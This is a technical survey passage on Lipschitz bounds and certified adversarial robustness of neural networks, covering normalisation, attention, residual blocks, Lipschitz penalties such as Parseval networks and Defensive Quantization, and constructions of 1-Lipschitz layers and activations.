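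The theorem establishes a worst case for specially chosen weights. In experiments with two features, the distance between the constructed pair of batches grew exponentially with depth, but random nearby pairs showed almost no growth, even at the 95th percentile. The proof also omits ε. Without it, even a single normalisation layer has no finite Lipschitz constant, because a feature's length across the batch can be arbitrarily close to zero. With a typical ε of 0.00001, the division can magnify differences by a factor of at most about 316 per layer. The authors say their conclusion still holds with ε, but their proof does not cover that case.

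They also looked for the effect in trained networks by adding different kinds of noise to images. On CIFAR-10, a 56-layer ResNet with batch normalisation was much more robust to noise that changed only the strength of patterns already in the image than to pixel-by-pixel noise of the same energy. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, small networks with batch normalisation often stayed accurate under weak noise but failed abruptly as the noise grew stronger. Matching networks without batch normalisation lost accuracy more gradually.

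These experiments support the theorem only loosely, because the theorem concerns redundancy among features across a batch, while the experiments manipulated redundancy among the rows and columns of a single picture. Noise that shifted whole rows or columns was also harmful, though it often lowered the picture's rank, a measure of this redundancy, or left it unchanged. The paper also does not discuss fixed statistics. The multiplication factors above give a bound for a deployed network that uses them, regardless of the theorem, but their product can be very large.

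Layer normalisation, the usual choice in transformers, stays nonlinear in deployment because it computes a mean and standard deviation from each input's own features. Its amplification grows without limit as the spread of those features approaches zero, unless the constant ε in the denominator caps it. For an older, related layer that divides x by (ε + ‖x‖²)^γ, with γ between 0.5 and 1, Szegedy and colleagues bound the Lipschitz constant by 1/ε^γ.

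### Attention

A transformer represents its input as a sequence of tokens, each a list of numbers. For each token, attention computes a weighted average over the whole sequence:

output for token i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, with weights wᵢⱼ proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Here the query qᵢ, the key kⱼ and the value vⱼ are linear functions of the tokens, d is the number of features in each, and the weights for each i add up to 1. Because the weights depend on the input, the layer has no single matrix whose norm would bound how much it can enlarge a difference.

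An example with one number per token shows why no finite constant exists. Let query, key and value all equal the token itself, and take the sequence (0, t, −t). The first token's scores are all zero, so the three weights are equal and its output is 0. If we raise the first token slightly to s, its scores with the other two become st and −st. The average tilts towards t, and the output is about

s · (1 + 2t²) / 3

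The amplification is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100. With t = 100, raising the first token by 0.001 moves its output from 0 to about 6.7. The amplification grows without limit as t increases, even though every weight is fixed at 1.

If the size of the tokens is bounded, the Lipschitz constant is finite, but in this example it grows with the square of the bound. Layer normalisation before attention bounds the size of the tokens, but it also greatly amplifies differences when a token's features are nearly equal.

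Brau and colleagues describe several substitutes for the dot product. One scores two tokens by the negative squared distance between query and key. In the example, the distant tokens t and −t get almost no weight when t is large, so they no longer dominate the result. The resulting bound worsens with sequence length. A less drastic change is to rescale the attention scores during training.

LipsFormer changes several components of the transformer to give it a finite Lipschitz constant. Its attention uses cosine similarity, which keeps the scores within a fixed range because it depends on the angle between query and key. Computing this similarity requires dividing by the vectors' lengths, which again needs a safeguard near zero. LipsFormer also centres the features instead of using layer normalisation, and puts weights on the residual branches. According to Brau and colleagues, such designs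 have so far been more useful for stabilising training than for certification, and no transformer has certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Skip connections

Each residual block contributes a factor of 1 + C to the product bound. For three blocks whose branches have constants C₁, C₂ and C₃, the bound is

(1 + C₁)(1 + C₂)(1 + C₃)

Multiplying this out gives eight terms, one for each route a difference can take through the network. The term 1 corresponds to the route that skips every branch, and C₁C₃ to the route through the first and third. The number of routes doubles with each block, and the bound adds their contributions as if all the differences pointed the same way. When a network concatenates the outputs of parallel branches, as GoogLeNet does, the differences occupy separate features, so the combined constant is at most the square root of the sum of the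 branches' squared constants.

These factors ignore cancellation between the skip connection and the branch. For example, a block with a single feature that computes x − ReLU(x) returns negative numbers unchanged and maps positive ones to zero. It never increases the distance between two inputs, yet its factor is 2. For 50 such blocks in sequence, the bound exceeds 10¹⁵, while the true Lipschitz constant is 1.

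LipLT recovers the cancellation here. For a block Hx + G · ReLU(Wx), where H is the matrix on the skip connection, Fazlyab and colleagues replace the usual bound ‖H‖ + ‖G‖‖W‖ with

‖H + ½GW‖ + ½‖G‖‖W‖

With H = 1, G = −1 and W = 1, this gives ½ + ½ = 1, which is the exact constant. It is also exact for x + ReLU(x), which doubles differences between positive numbers: 1½ + ½ = 2. A residual block can therefore be non-expansive if its branch subtracts from the skip connection in the right proportion. Some 1-Lipschitz layers use this structure.

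## Penalising expansion during training

Ordinary training puts no limit on the layers' Lipschitz constants, and the resulting bounds are usually far too large to guarantee anything. The mildest remedy adds a second term to the loss:

training loss = classification loss + strength × expansion penalty

The penalty rises as the layers stretch differences more. Expansion therefore lowers the total training loss only where it reduces the classification loss by more than it adds to the penalty. A penalty alone provides no guarantee, because it does not prevent any layer from expanding.

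### Deep contractive networks

Three years before Liao and colleagues' experiment, Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, added a penalty to their classifier's training after a denoiser had proved inadequate. The denoiser, a small network trained to turn adversarial digits back into clean ones, removed at least 90% of the errors. But when they attacked the denoiser and the classifier as one network, the average distortion needed to fool their convolutional network fell to 0.038, from 0.095 for the classifier alone.

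The natural penalty is the size of the whole network's Jacobian at each training image. Training on it is expensive, so Gu and Rigazio penalised each layer's own Jacobian instead:

penalty = Σ λ_k · ‖∂h_k / ∂h_(k−1)‖

Here h_k stands for the activations after layer k, λ_k is that layer's penalty strength, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. They called the result a deep contractive network.

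| Network (MNIST) | Test error, without and with penalty | Distortion needed, without and with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.8%, 2.3% | 0.084, 0.107 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.6%, 2.0% | 0.087, 0.102 |
| Autoencoder-based | 2.0%, 2.0% | 0.098, 0.106 |
| Convolutional | 0.9%, 1.2% | 0.095, 0.106 |

The attacker needed 8% to 27% more distortion but still succeeded on every image. Adding random noise to every layer during training achieved much of this gain with less computation. It raised the distortion needed to fool the 200-unit network to 0.099, close to the 0.102 achieved with the penalty.

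The penalty's design also has a weakness, because it measures expansion only at the training images. An attacker moves away from these images, and Storm and colleagues found that growth can be larger a short distance from a clean input.

### Penalising or capping the largest singular value

Penalising the weights directly removes the dependence on particular images. The standard way to do so is weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, point out that a squared version of the layer-wise Jacobian penalty reduces to weight decay if the activation functions are ignored. The sum of a matrix's squared weights equals the sum of its squared singular values, so weight decay shrinks every direction, including those that carry useful information. Yoshida and Miyato penalise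 only the largest singular value σ of each weight matrix:

training loss = classification loss + (λ/2) · Σ σ(W_k)²

The penalty's gradient for one layer is λσuvᵀ, where v is the input direction that the layer stretches most and u is the direction of the resulting output. Power iteration finds both u and v. In the paper's experiments, one iteration per training step, starting from the previous step's v, was enough because the weights change little between steps.

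The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has singular values 3 and 1. If the penalty strength times the learning rate is 0.1, one step of weight decay changes them to 2.7 and 0.9, while one step of the spectral penalty changes them to 2.7 and 1. Weight decay leaves their ratio at 3, so by itself it only rescales the layer. The spectral penalty lowers the ratio to 2.7. In the ten-layer example, the class changed because of the ratio between the two stretching factors, 1.2 and 0.9.

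Yoshida and Miyato tested how their penalty affected accuracy on new images, not resistance to attack. A DenseNet (a densely connected convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-100 in large batches reached a test accuracy of 63.9% without a penalty, 67.1% with weight decay and 69.7% with the spectral penalty. With small batches, weight decay gave slightly higher accuracy than the spectral penalty.

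In *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018) raised two objections to Yoshida and Miyato's penalty. It uses the norm of the flattened kernel, which can be far from the norm of the convolution. It also adds up the squared norms of the layers, while the bound on the network is the product of the norms. The penalty can therefore be smaller for a network with a larger bound. For example, two layers with norms 3 and 1/3 have a product of 1 and squared norms that sum to 9.1, while two layers with norms of 1.5 have a product of 2.25 and squared norms that sum to only 4.5.

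Gouk and colleagues used a cap instead: after each training step, a projection returns any layer that exceeds a chosen norm to the permitted range. Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, give the usual rule for a cap c:

W ← W / max(1, σ(W)/c)

Layers below the cap stay as they are. A cap of c = 1.5 halves the example matrix, which reduces its singular values from 3 and 1 to 1.5 and 0.5. Lowering only the singular values above the cap would give 1.5 and 1, preserving more of the layer, but that requires a full singular value decomposition. Power iteration also tends to underestimate σ, so a layer can remain slightly above the cap.

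There is no such error under the maximum norm. Gouk and colleagues show that a convolution's norm is then the largest sum of absolute kernel weights feeding any single output channel.

Gouk, Pfahringer and colleagues (2018) proposed a variant, *MaxGain*, that takes less computation but is unsuitable as a defence. It replaces the norm in the rule with the largest ratio ‖Wx‖/‖x‖ measured on the current batch of training examples. They intended it to improve accuracy on new data, and limiting expansion where the data lie may be enough for that, but an attacker's perturbation need not lie there. If a layer multiplies feature 1 by 5 and leaves feature 2 unchanged, the measured ratio for the clean activation (0.02, 1) is 1.005, but a difference of (0.05, 0) grows fivefold.

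### Parseval networks

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, aimed to keep every hidden layer non-expansive without computing its largest singular value at all. Their penalty for a weight matrix W is

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²

where I is the identity matrix. For a square matrix it is zero exactly when all the singular values equal 1. Values below 1 add to the penalty too, so training cannot satisfy it by shrinking the layer towards zero. (If W has fewer rows than columns, WᵀW cannot equal I. The penalty then has a constant part that does not affect training, and its minimum is still at singular values of 1.)

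After each ordinary training step, Cisse and colleagues take one step down the gradient of this penalty:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

The step changes each singular value s separately, to s + βs(1 − s²), and leaves the singular directions unchanged. With β = ½, a value of 1.2 becomes 0.936, then 0.994, then 0.99995 over three steps. Brau and colleagues identify the β = ½ case as a classical algorithm for making a matrix orthogonal, which converges if all the singular values start between 0 and 1.

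Minimising the penalty fully after every weight update takes a lot of computation and can move the weights far from where the classification loss had put them, so Cisse and colleagues minimised it only partially. For the CIFAR networks they used a single step with β = 0.0003, which lowers a singular value of 1.2 by only 0.00016. If the classification loss pushes the value up by the same amount at each step, it stays at 1.2. In practice, the singular values often stayed close to 1. In a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10, they were tightly concentrated around 1, while ordinary training produced nearly as many small values as large ones.

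A convolution can expand differences even when its flattened kernel has norm 1. To correct for this, Cisse and colleagues divide the output by the square root of the number of positions in the kernel (3 for a 3×3 kernel). This ensures that the layer never expands differences.

They also changed the residual blocks, which can double a difference even if the branch never expands one. A Parseval block computes a weighted average of its input x and the branch output g(x):

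output = a · x + b · g(x), with a and b not negative and a + b = 1

The block is non-expansive if g is. Training learns a and b, and a projection after each step restores the condition. For example, if a step leaves them at 0.7 and 0.5, subtracting 0.1 from each gives 0.6 and 0.4, which sum to 1. The last layer gets only ordinary weight decay, so it sets the scale of the scores.

The table compares Wide ResNets with and without these changes. Perturbation size is a percentage of the image's Euclidean length.

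| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 1% | Accuracy at 2.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.6% | 76.6% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Parseval | 96.3% | 81.8% | 69.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary, adversarially trained | 95.5% | 86.8% | 84.9% |
| CIFAR-10, Parseval, adversarially trained | 96.1% | 86.9% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 79.7% | 44.6% | 34.5% |
| CIFAR-100, Parseval | 80.7% | 55.4% | 41.2% |
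| CIFAR-100, ordinary, adversarially trained | 79.2% | 56.7% | 51.8% |
| CIFAR-100, Parseval, adversarially trained | 80.2% | 58.9% | 39.6% |

Clean accuracy rose slightly, which was encouraging for a method that restricts the network. The robustness results are weaker than they look, because every figure comes from the one-step attack and the perturbations are small. Changing every pixel value of a uniform mid-grey image by 8/255 changes the image, treated as a vector, by about 6% of its length. Against larger perturbations on CIFAR-100, the method combined with adversarial training scored 39.6%, while adversarial training alone scored 51.8%. This contradicts Cisse and colleagues' conclusion that the combination works well against such perturbations.

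### Defensive Quantization

Lin and colleagues found that rounding hidden activations to a few bits removes small differences and enlarges larger ones. For example, eight levels (3 bits) spaced evenly from 0 to 6 are about 0.86 apart, so activations between 0 and 0.43 round to 0, and those just above 0.43 round to 0.86. A change from 0.1 to 0.3 disappears after rounding, but a change from 0.3 to 0.5 becomes a change of 0.86, more than four times as large.

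If activations were spread evenly between thresholds, a shift of 0.2 would move 23% of them across a threshold, and the root-mean-square difference would double to about 0.41. The reduction that Lin and colleagues measured for weak attacks probably depends on the many activations that lie near zero, well below the first threshold.

Their remedy, Defensive Quantization, tries to keep the difference small enough for rounding to erase at every layer. It takes over the Parseval penalty and the averaged residual blocks, but puts the penalty into the loss:

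training loss = classification loss + (β/2) · Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖²

Rounding has zero gradient almost everywhere, which would stop both training and gradient attacks, so Lin and colleagues computed gradients as if the rounding were absent. This matters for the evaluation because *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) attributes severe gradient masking to rounded activations. In gradient masking, the gradients become useless to an attacker although the network is no more robust.

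The next table gives the accuracy of a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 under a one-step attack at 8/255.

| Penalty strength β | Full precision | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits | 5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.3% | 9.0% | 8.5% | 14.1% | 19.0% | 30.2% |
| 0.0003 | 41.8% | 43.2% | 41.1% | 40.1% | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| 0.0006 | 45.7% | 48.3% | 47.9% | 43.8% | 43.9% | 44.6% |
| 0.001 | 49.1% | 51.3% | 50.4% | 51.3% | 49.8% | 51.8% |

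At 5 bits, the penalty raised accuracy under attack from 30.2% to 51.8%, above the 39.3% of the unpenalised full-precision network. Most of this advantage came from the penalty, which brought the full-precision network to 49.1%, and rounding added the other 2.7 points. The penalty also made coarse rounding practical, raising clean accuracy with 1-bit activations from 42.0% to 95.8%.

A one-step attack is very weak by present standards. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes AutoAttack, the set of four attacks used in Yun and colleagues' tests, as a common choice for reliable comparison. Lin and colleagues did run projected gradient descent, with ten steps at 8/255, on a 1-bit network with β = 0.002:

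| Training | One-step attack, without and with Defensive Quantization | Ten-step attack, without and with Defensive Quantization |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39%, 53% | 1%, 4% |
| Adversarial, one step from a random start | 52%, 63% | 43%, 50% |
| Adversarial, projected gradient descent | 46%, 53% | 44%, 50% |

Under the stronger attack, Defensive Quantization adds six or seven points when combined with adversarial training, but almost nothing without it. The attack uses only ten steps, and a stronger one might reduce the six- or seven-point gain further.

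Lin and colleagues describe a network trained with this penalty as non-expansive, but their method does not guarantee that. They apply the penalty to flattened kernels and mention no correction like the one Cisse and colleagues use. A 3×3 convolution that satisfies the penalty perfectly could therefore still enlarge a difference threefold. Each convolution is also followed by batch normalisation, and the penalty does not cover its scaling factors.

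They also report better resistance to attacks transferred from another network, and take this as evidence against gradient masking. Their CIFAR-10 results show better resistance only for adversarially trained networks. With ordinary training, accuracy under a transferred ten-step attack fell from 64% to 50% when they added Defensive Quantization.

Song, Ranjan and Li (2021), in *Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness*, reproduced the finding that rounded networks are more vulnerable, and proposed a different remedy. They rounded weights instead of activations, and found that adversarially trained networks suffered most. With 3-bit weights throughout, the clean accuracy of one such CIFAR-10 network fell from 87.3% to 19.8%. Giving extra bits to selected layers raised it to 83.7%. Anyone who combines adversarial training with low-precision weights should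 therefore test the network again after rounding.

### Strength, layers and adversarial training

Clean accuracy is a poor guide to choosing the penalty's strength, β. For a 4-bit network, Lin and colleagues found that accuracy under attack peaked at β = 0.002 and declined slowly at larger values, while clean accuracy hardly changed. β therefore has to be tuned on held-out images under an iterated attack. Published values do not carry over between methods, because the learning rate scales the penalty in Lin and colleagues' method, where it is part of the loss, but not in Cisse and colleagues' method, where it is a separate step.

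The methods also differ in which layers they constrain. Cisse and colleagues constrain the hidden layers and use weight decay for the last one. *On Lipschitz Regularization of Convolutional Layers using Toeplitz Matrix Theory* (2020) penalises the layers with large Lipschitz constants. This is a sensible default, because a layer whose constant is already below 1 needs no further penalty, and shrinking it discards information.

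The evidence for these methods is strongest when they are combined with adversarial training. Networks trained adversarially often do much better on attacked training images than on attacked test images, and limiting the norms narrows the gap. Farnia and colleagues capped the norms of an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10, choosing the cap from four to six candidates on 500 held-out images. The cap raised accuracy under attack by 9 points when added to one-step adversarial training and by 11 points when added to 15-step training. Used alone, the cap also improved accuracy under attack, but by less than adversarial training did. The Toeplitz paper also reports consistent gains over adversarial training alone, under both projected gradient descent and the Carlini–Wagner attack.

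### How failure shows

The classification loss can outweigh the penalty, and singular values then settle above 1. This is not visible in the training loss, because one large singular value among hundreds adds little to the penalty. Luo and colleagues call how Lipschitz constants evolve during training an open problem, so a builder has to measure the change by logging each layer's largest singular value.

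The constraint can also hold without making the network more robust. Cisse and colleagues tested a version with near-orthogonal weights but ordinary residual sums. On CIFAR-10 it beat the unconstrained network at small perturbations, but at a perturbation size of 2.2% its accuracy was 61.4%, compared with 67.2% for the unconstrained network. Lowering the Lipschitz bound also does not help if the margin shrinks in proportion, so the quantity to track is the margin divided by the bound.

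False robustness is easy to detect when adding attack steps removes it, as in the fall from 53% to 4%. A subtler sign is higher accuracy under direct attacks than under transferred ones, since an attacker with full access to the network should never do worse. Lin and colleagues saw this in a network adversarially trained with the plain one-step attack, which had 94.2% accuracy under a direct one-step attack and 51.7% under a transferred one. Cisse and colleagues also used one-step perturbations for adversarial training, so their adversarially trained results may be inflated in the same way.

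### What has replaced penalties

Penalties are still used where a modest gain in measured robustness is enough. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) lists penalties on weights and gradients among the main ways to control a Lipschitz constant. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) adds a Lipschitz-motivated penalty to fast adversarial training, which saves time by generating perturbations in very few steps. This penalty outperformed the others in the paper's comparison under every attack tested.

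Work on certified robustness has largely replaced penalties with layers that satisfy the Lipschitz constraint exactly. Brau and colleagues point out that the Parseval update, which is stopped after a few steps, leaves the weights close to orthogonal but does not strictly bound the Lipschitz constant. Most current work on certified Lipschitz networks instead computes the weights with a formula that guarantees the bound, so no training step can violate it.

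## Building layers that cannot expand a difference

The usual way to build a 1-Lipschitz (non-expansive) layer is to train an unconstrained matrix θ and compute the layer's weights from it with a fixed formula, W = Φ(θ), which ensures that no singular value of W exceeds 1. Every θ gives permitted weights, so gradient descent can adjust θ as usual.

### Why layers should preserve distances

Shrinking a perturbation does not help if the margin shrinks with it. If the difference between pictures of cats and dogs shrinks by 10% at each layer, only 0.5% of it is left after 50 layers. The product bound is still 1, so the network can be guaranteed to resist only very small perturbations.

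An orthogonal layer's singular values all equal 1, so it preserves the length of every difference. The product bound is loose mainly because successive layers stretch different directions most, and orthogonal layers remove this mismatch by scaling all directions equally.

*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) derives a similar requirement from the gradient. A 1-Lipschitz score gives the largest margin between two classes if it changes by one unit per unit of distance between them, so that its gradient has length 1. Backpropagation passes this gradient back through the layers, and no 1-Lipschitz layer can lengthen it. If one layer shortens the gradient, the remaining layers cannot restore its length. Every layer, including the activation functions, therefore has to preserve the gradient's length.

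Training does not seem to need exactly orthogonal layers. In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) tested three kinds of layer that are allowed to contract and found no evidence of vanishing gradients. This is probably because training makes such layers almost orthogonal, as Hu and colleagues report for the same three kinds. One exception appears in the *Technical Appendix of "1-Lipschitz Layers Compared"* (2024), where a network of "sandwich" layers, which enclose a ReLU between two jointly constrained matrices, had a gradient about 500,000 times smaller at its first layer than at its last.

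### From a free matrix to a permitted one

Take the free matrix θ with rows (3, 0.5) and (0, 1). Its singular values are 3.05 and 0.98. The simplest formula divides it by its spectral norm:

W = θ / ‖θ‖

The new singular values are 1 and 0.32, so the layer preserves the size of a difference in one direction and shrinks it to about a third in the other. Power iteration underestimates the norm, so a layer normalized with that estimate can still expand some differences slightly.

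Almost-orthogonal rescaling (AOL), which Prach and Lampert (2022) introduced in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, needs no iteration and gives each column its own scale:

W = θD, where D is diagonal with entries dᵢ = 1 / √(Σⱼ |θᵀθ|ᵢⱼ)

To prove this, let G = θᵀθ. The squared length of Wx is the sum of Gᵢⱼ(dᵢxᵢ)(dⱼxⱼ) over all i and j. Since 2uv is never more than u² + v², this sum is at most Σᵢ dᵢ²xᵢ² Σⱼ|Gᵢⱼ|. By the definition of dᵢ, this bound reduces to Σᵢ xᵢ², the squared length of x.

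In the example, θᵀθ has rows (9, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.25), so AOL divides the first column of θ by √10.5 and the second by √2.75. The singular values become 1 and 0.56, and the smaller one is a clear improvement on 0.32. If the columns of θ are perpendicular, θᵀθ is diagonal and AOL gives every column length 1, so a square matrix becomes orthogonal.

Other formulas give an orthogonal matrix for any θ. Two of them start from the skew-symmetric matrix A = θ − θᵀ, whose transpose is −A. One takes its exponential:

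W = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

Transposing exp(A) gives exp(−A), which is its inverse, and a matrix whose transpose is its inverse is orthogonal. The other formula, the Cayley transform, replaces the infinite series with a matrix inversion:

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

In the example, A has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0). The exponential is a rotation by half a radian, about 29 degrees, and the Cayley transform is a rotation by 53 degrees in the opposite direction. The diagonal entries of θ, 3 and 1, cancel in the subtraction, so they don't affect either result. Both formulas can produce rotations but not reflections.

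The polar factor θ(θᵀθ)^(−1/2) is the orthogonal matrix closest to θ. *LOT* (layer-wise orthogonal training, 2022) uses this formula and computes the inverse square root by Newton's method.

A block reflector (BRO, for block reflector orthogonal) has the formula

W = I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ

The resulting matrix reverses the part of the input that lies in the span of θ's columns and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. θ needs fewer columns than rows because a square invertible θ always gives −I, which leaves nothing to learn. Using only the second column of the example matrix, (0.5, 1), as θ gives a reflection.

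| Construction | Rows of the result | Singular values |
|---|---|---|
| Division by the spectral norm | (0.98, 0.16), (0, 0.33) | 1, 0.32 |
| AOL | (0.93, 0.30), (0, 0.60) | 1, 0.56 |
| Exponential | (0.88, 0.48), (−0.48, 0.88) | 1, 1 |
| Cayley transform | (0.6, −0.8), (0.8, 0.6) | 1, 1 |
| Polar factor | (0.99, 0.12), (−0.12, 0.99) | 1, 1 |
| Block reflector, second column only | (0.6, −0.8), (−0.8, −0.6) | 1, 1 |

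### Residual layers that subtract

The convex potential layer (CPL), from *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021), is a residual block that subtracts its branch from the skip connection and uses the same matrix twice:

output = x − (2/‖W‖²) · Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b)

Suppose two inputs differ by δ. The ReLU's inputs then differ by Wδ, and its outputs by SWδ, where S is a diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and 1. The outputs of the whole layer differ by

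(I − (2/‖W‖²) · WᵀSW) δ

The matrix WᵀSW is symmetric, with eigenvalues between 0 and ‖W‖², so the matrix in brackets has eigenvalues between −1 and 1 and cannot lengthen δ. Geometrically, the layer moves x one gradient step downhill on a convex surface. Two points that each take such a step cannot end up farther apart as long as the step size is at most 2/‖W‖², which is the size the layer uses.

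The SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) replaces the spectral norm with AOL's sums, which removes the power iteration and gives each neuron its own step size. *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) introduced SLL as part of an effort to bring spectral normalisation, orthogonal layers, CPL and AOL into one framework, since researchers had derived them in very different ways.

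### Extending the formulas to convolutions

A convolution's full matrix is too large for any of these formulas, so designers work either on the kernel or on frequencies.

Methods that work on the kernel produce an ordinary small kernel or use a few ordinary convolutions. AOL convolves the kernel with itself to get the entries of θᵀθ and uses them to compute one scale per input channel. BCOP (block convolution orthogonal parameterisation) makes 2k − 1 small matrices orthogonal with the iteration behind the Parseval update, then assembles them into an orthogonal k×k kernel. Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) makes the kernel skew-symmetric and computes the exponential of the convolution by applying the kernel to the image repeatedly and adding up the terms of the series. Prach and colleagues describe an implementation with 5 terms in training and 12 in deployment. Because SOC first scales the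 kernel to a norm of at most 1, the terms left out after the first five add up to less than 1% of the input's length.

The alternative is to use the Fourier transform, which turns the convolution into small matrices Ŵ(ω), one per frequency, and constrain those. The convolution is orthogonal if all of them are. *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* (2021) applies the Cayley transform to each matrix, and LOT and BRO apply their own formulas in the same way. Transforming the orthogonal matrices back would give a kernel as large as the image. Brau and colleagues explain that the layer therefore multiplies in frequency space and transforms only the output back, both in training and in deployment.

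The methods differ greatly in the computing resources they need. The next table applies leading-order formulas from Prach and colleagues to the earlier example layer, with 3×3 kernels, a 32×32 image and 64 channels. A plain convolution of this size needs about 9.7 billion multiplications for a batch of 256 images. The last two columns show the additional resources needed to compute the weights from θ, which happens once per training step.

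| Method | Work on the input | Multiplications to compute the weights | Numbers stored to compute them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | One convolution | 21 million | 0.18 million |
| BCOP, 3 iterations | One convolution | 9 million | 0.15 million |
| SOC | 5 convolutions in training, 12 in deployment | Very few | 0.04 million |
| CPL | Two convolutions | 38 million | 0.10 million |
| SLL | Two convolutions | 21 million | 0.18 million |
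| Cayley | Fourier transforms, one product per frequency | 270 million | 6.3 million |
| LOT, 10 iterations | Fourier transforms, one product per frequency | 10.7 billion | 168 million |

Computing LOT's weights takes more computation than convolving the whole batch. The computation for Cayley and LOT also grows with the number of pixels, which makes them unattractive for large images. Doubling the number of channels multiplies the computation needed for the weights by eight for most methods, but only by four for CPL and SOC.

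Operation counts do not predict running time exactly, because a graphics card does much of the work in parallel. The technical appendix lists how many passes through the CIFAR training images fit into two hours on one A100 card, with networks of about 25 million parameters: 522 for CPL, 367 for AOL, 353 for SLL, 201 for SOC, 94 for BCOP, 70 for Cayley and 11 for LOT. BCOP is slow despite having a low operation count and fewer parameters than the other networks. With about 100 million parameters, LOT did not fit into the card's 80 gigabytes of memory.

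In deployment the weights are fixed, so a system can compute them once and store them. AOL and BCOP then run as fast as ordinary convolutions. CPL and SLL still need two convolutions per layer, and SOC still needs several. Cayley runs about twice as fast as LOT because it uses a Fourier transform for real numbers instead of complex ones.

### Activations that do not waste distance

ReLU discards differences between negative numbers. If half the neurons are off, a typical difference loses half its squared length at each layer, and after ten layers only about 3% of its length is left. A ReLU preserves differences fully only where every neuron is on, and there the network is linear.

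The absolute value is a simple test. A plain ReLU network can compute it as

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A two-layer ReLU network can compute |x|. The first layer maps x to (x, −x), and the second adds the two results after the ReLU. Each layer's weight matrix has spectral norm √2. Scaling both down to norm 1 changes the output to |x|/2, which halves the slope and the margin.

Anil and colleagues proposed GroupSort, an activation that divides the features into groups and sorts the numbers in each. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin or MinMax and turns (1, 3) into (3, 1). If two inputs have the same order within each group, sorting rearranges them in the same way, so the distance between them does not change. If their orders differ, sorting can move them closer together but never further apart. For example, (1, 3) and (3, 1) both become (3, 1).

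Taking absolute values of individual features has the same properties, because it flips signs instead of rearranging numbers. The two activations are equivalent up to a rotation. For example, rotating (1, 3) by 45 degrees gives (−1.41, 2.83). Taking absolute values gives (1.41, 2.83), and rotating back gives (3, 1), the same result as sorting (1, 3) in descending order.

Hu and colleagues use this in LipNeXt, whose activation, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a share β of the features and leaves the rest unchanged. This is simpler for a graphics card than sorting. β also sets how nonlinear the layer is. A β of 0.75 worked best in their tests, although certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 varied by less than one percentage point for β between 0.5 and 1.

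The choice of activation matters because 1-Lipschitz networks tend to underfit. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) remarks that fitting the training data is generally harder for these networks than generalising from it, and proposes N-shaped functions as a more expressive alternative to MaxMin.

### What these networks can represent

No 1-Lipschitz network can approximate x² on a long interval, because the curve gets too steep. However, Anil and colleagues proved that networks with GroupSort and norm-constrained weights can approximate every single-output function that is itself 1-Lipschitz. Brau and colleagues point out that the proof uses the maximum norm, and that the result does not carry over directly to the Euclidean norm, which most certificates use.

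The proof uses a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. Under this theorem, a family of 1-Lipschitz functions can approximate every other 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set if the family meets two conditions. First, it must contain the maximum and minimum of any two of its members. Second, for any two points and any two values no further apart than the points, some member must take those values at those points. Sorting computes the maximum and minimum directly, unlike a plain ReLU layer with constrained weights.

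Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, showed that ReLU is sufficient if the layers are residual. The key step is that one layer of the CPL type can sort two numbers. With W = (−1, 1)/√2, which has norm 1, and no offset, the layer computes

(x₁, x₂) − 2Wᵀ ReLU(W(x₁, x₂)) = (max(x₁, x₂), min(x₁, x₂))

For the input (1, 3), the ReLU returns √2, and the subtraction adds 2 to the first number and takes 2 from the second, giving (3, 1). With a single feature and W = 1, the same kind of layer computes x − 2·ReLU(x), which equals −|x|. The ReLU still discards negative numbers, but the skip connection carries them past it.

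Any continuous piecewise linear function is a maximum of minimums of linear functions with offsets. If the whole function is 1-Lipschitz, none of these linear functions has a slope above 1. Sorting gives maximums and minimums, so a chain of sorting layers can represent the function exactly. Because 1-Lipschitz piecewise linear functions can come as close as we like to any 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set, chains of sorting layers can too.

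The first theorem requires the network as a whole to be 1-Lipschitz but puts no limit on the linear map that feeds the input into the residual layers. For example, a network that compares 100 similar linear functions of the input needs an input map that stacks all 100, with a norm of up to 10. Implementations usually limit that map's norm to 1, and the theorem does not show that networks with this limit can still approximate all the same functions.

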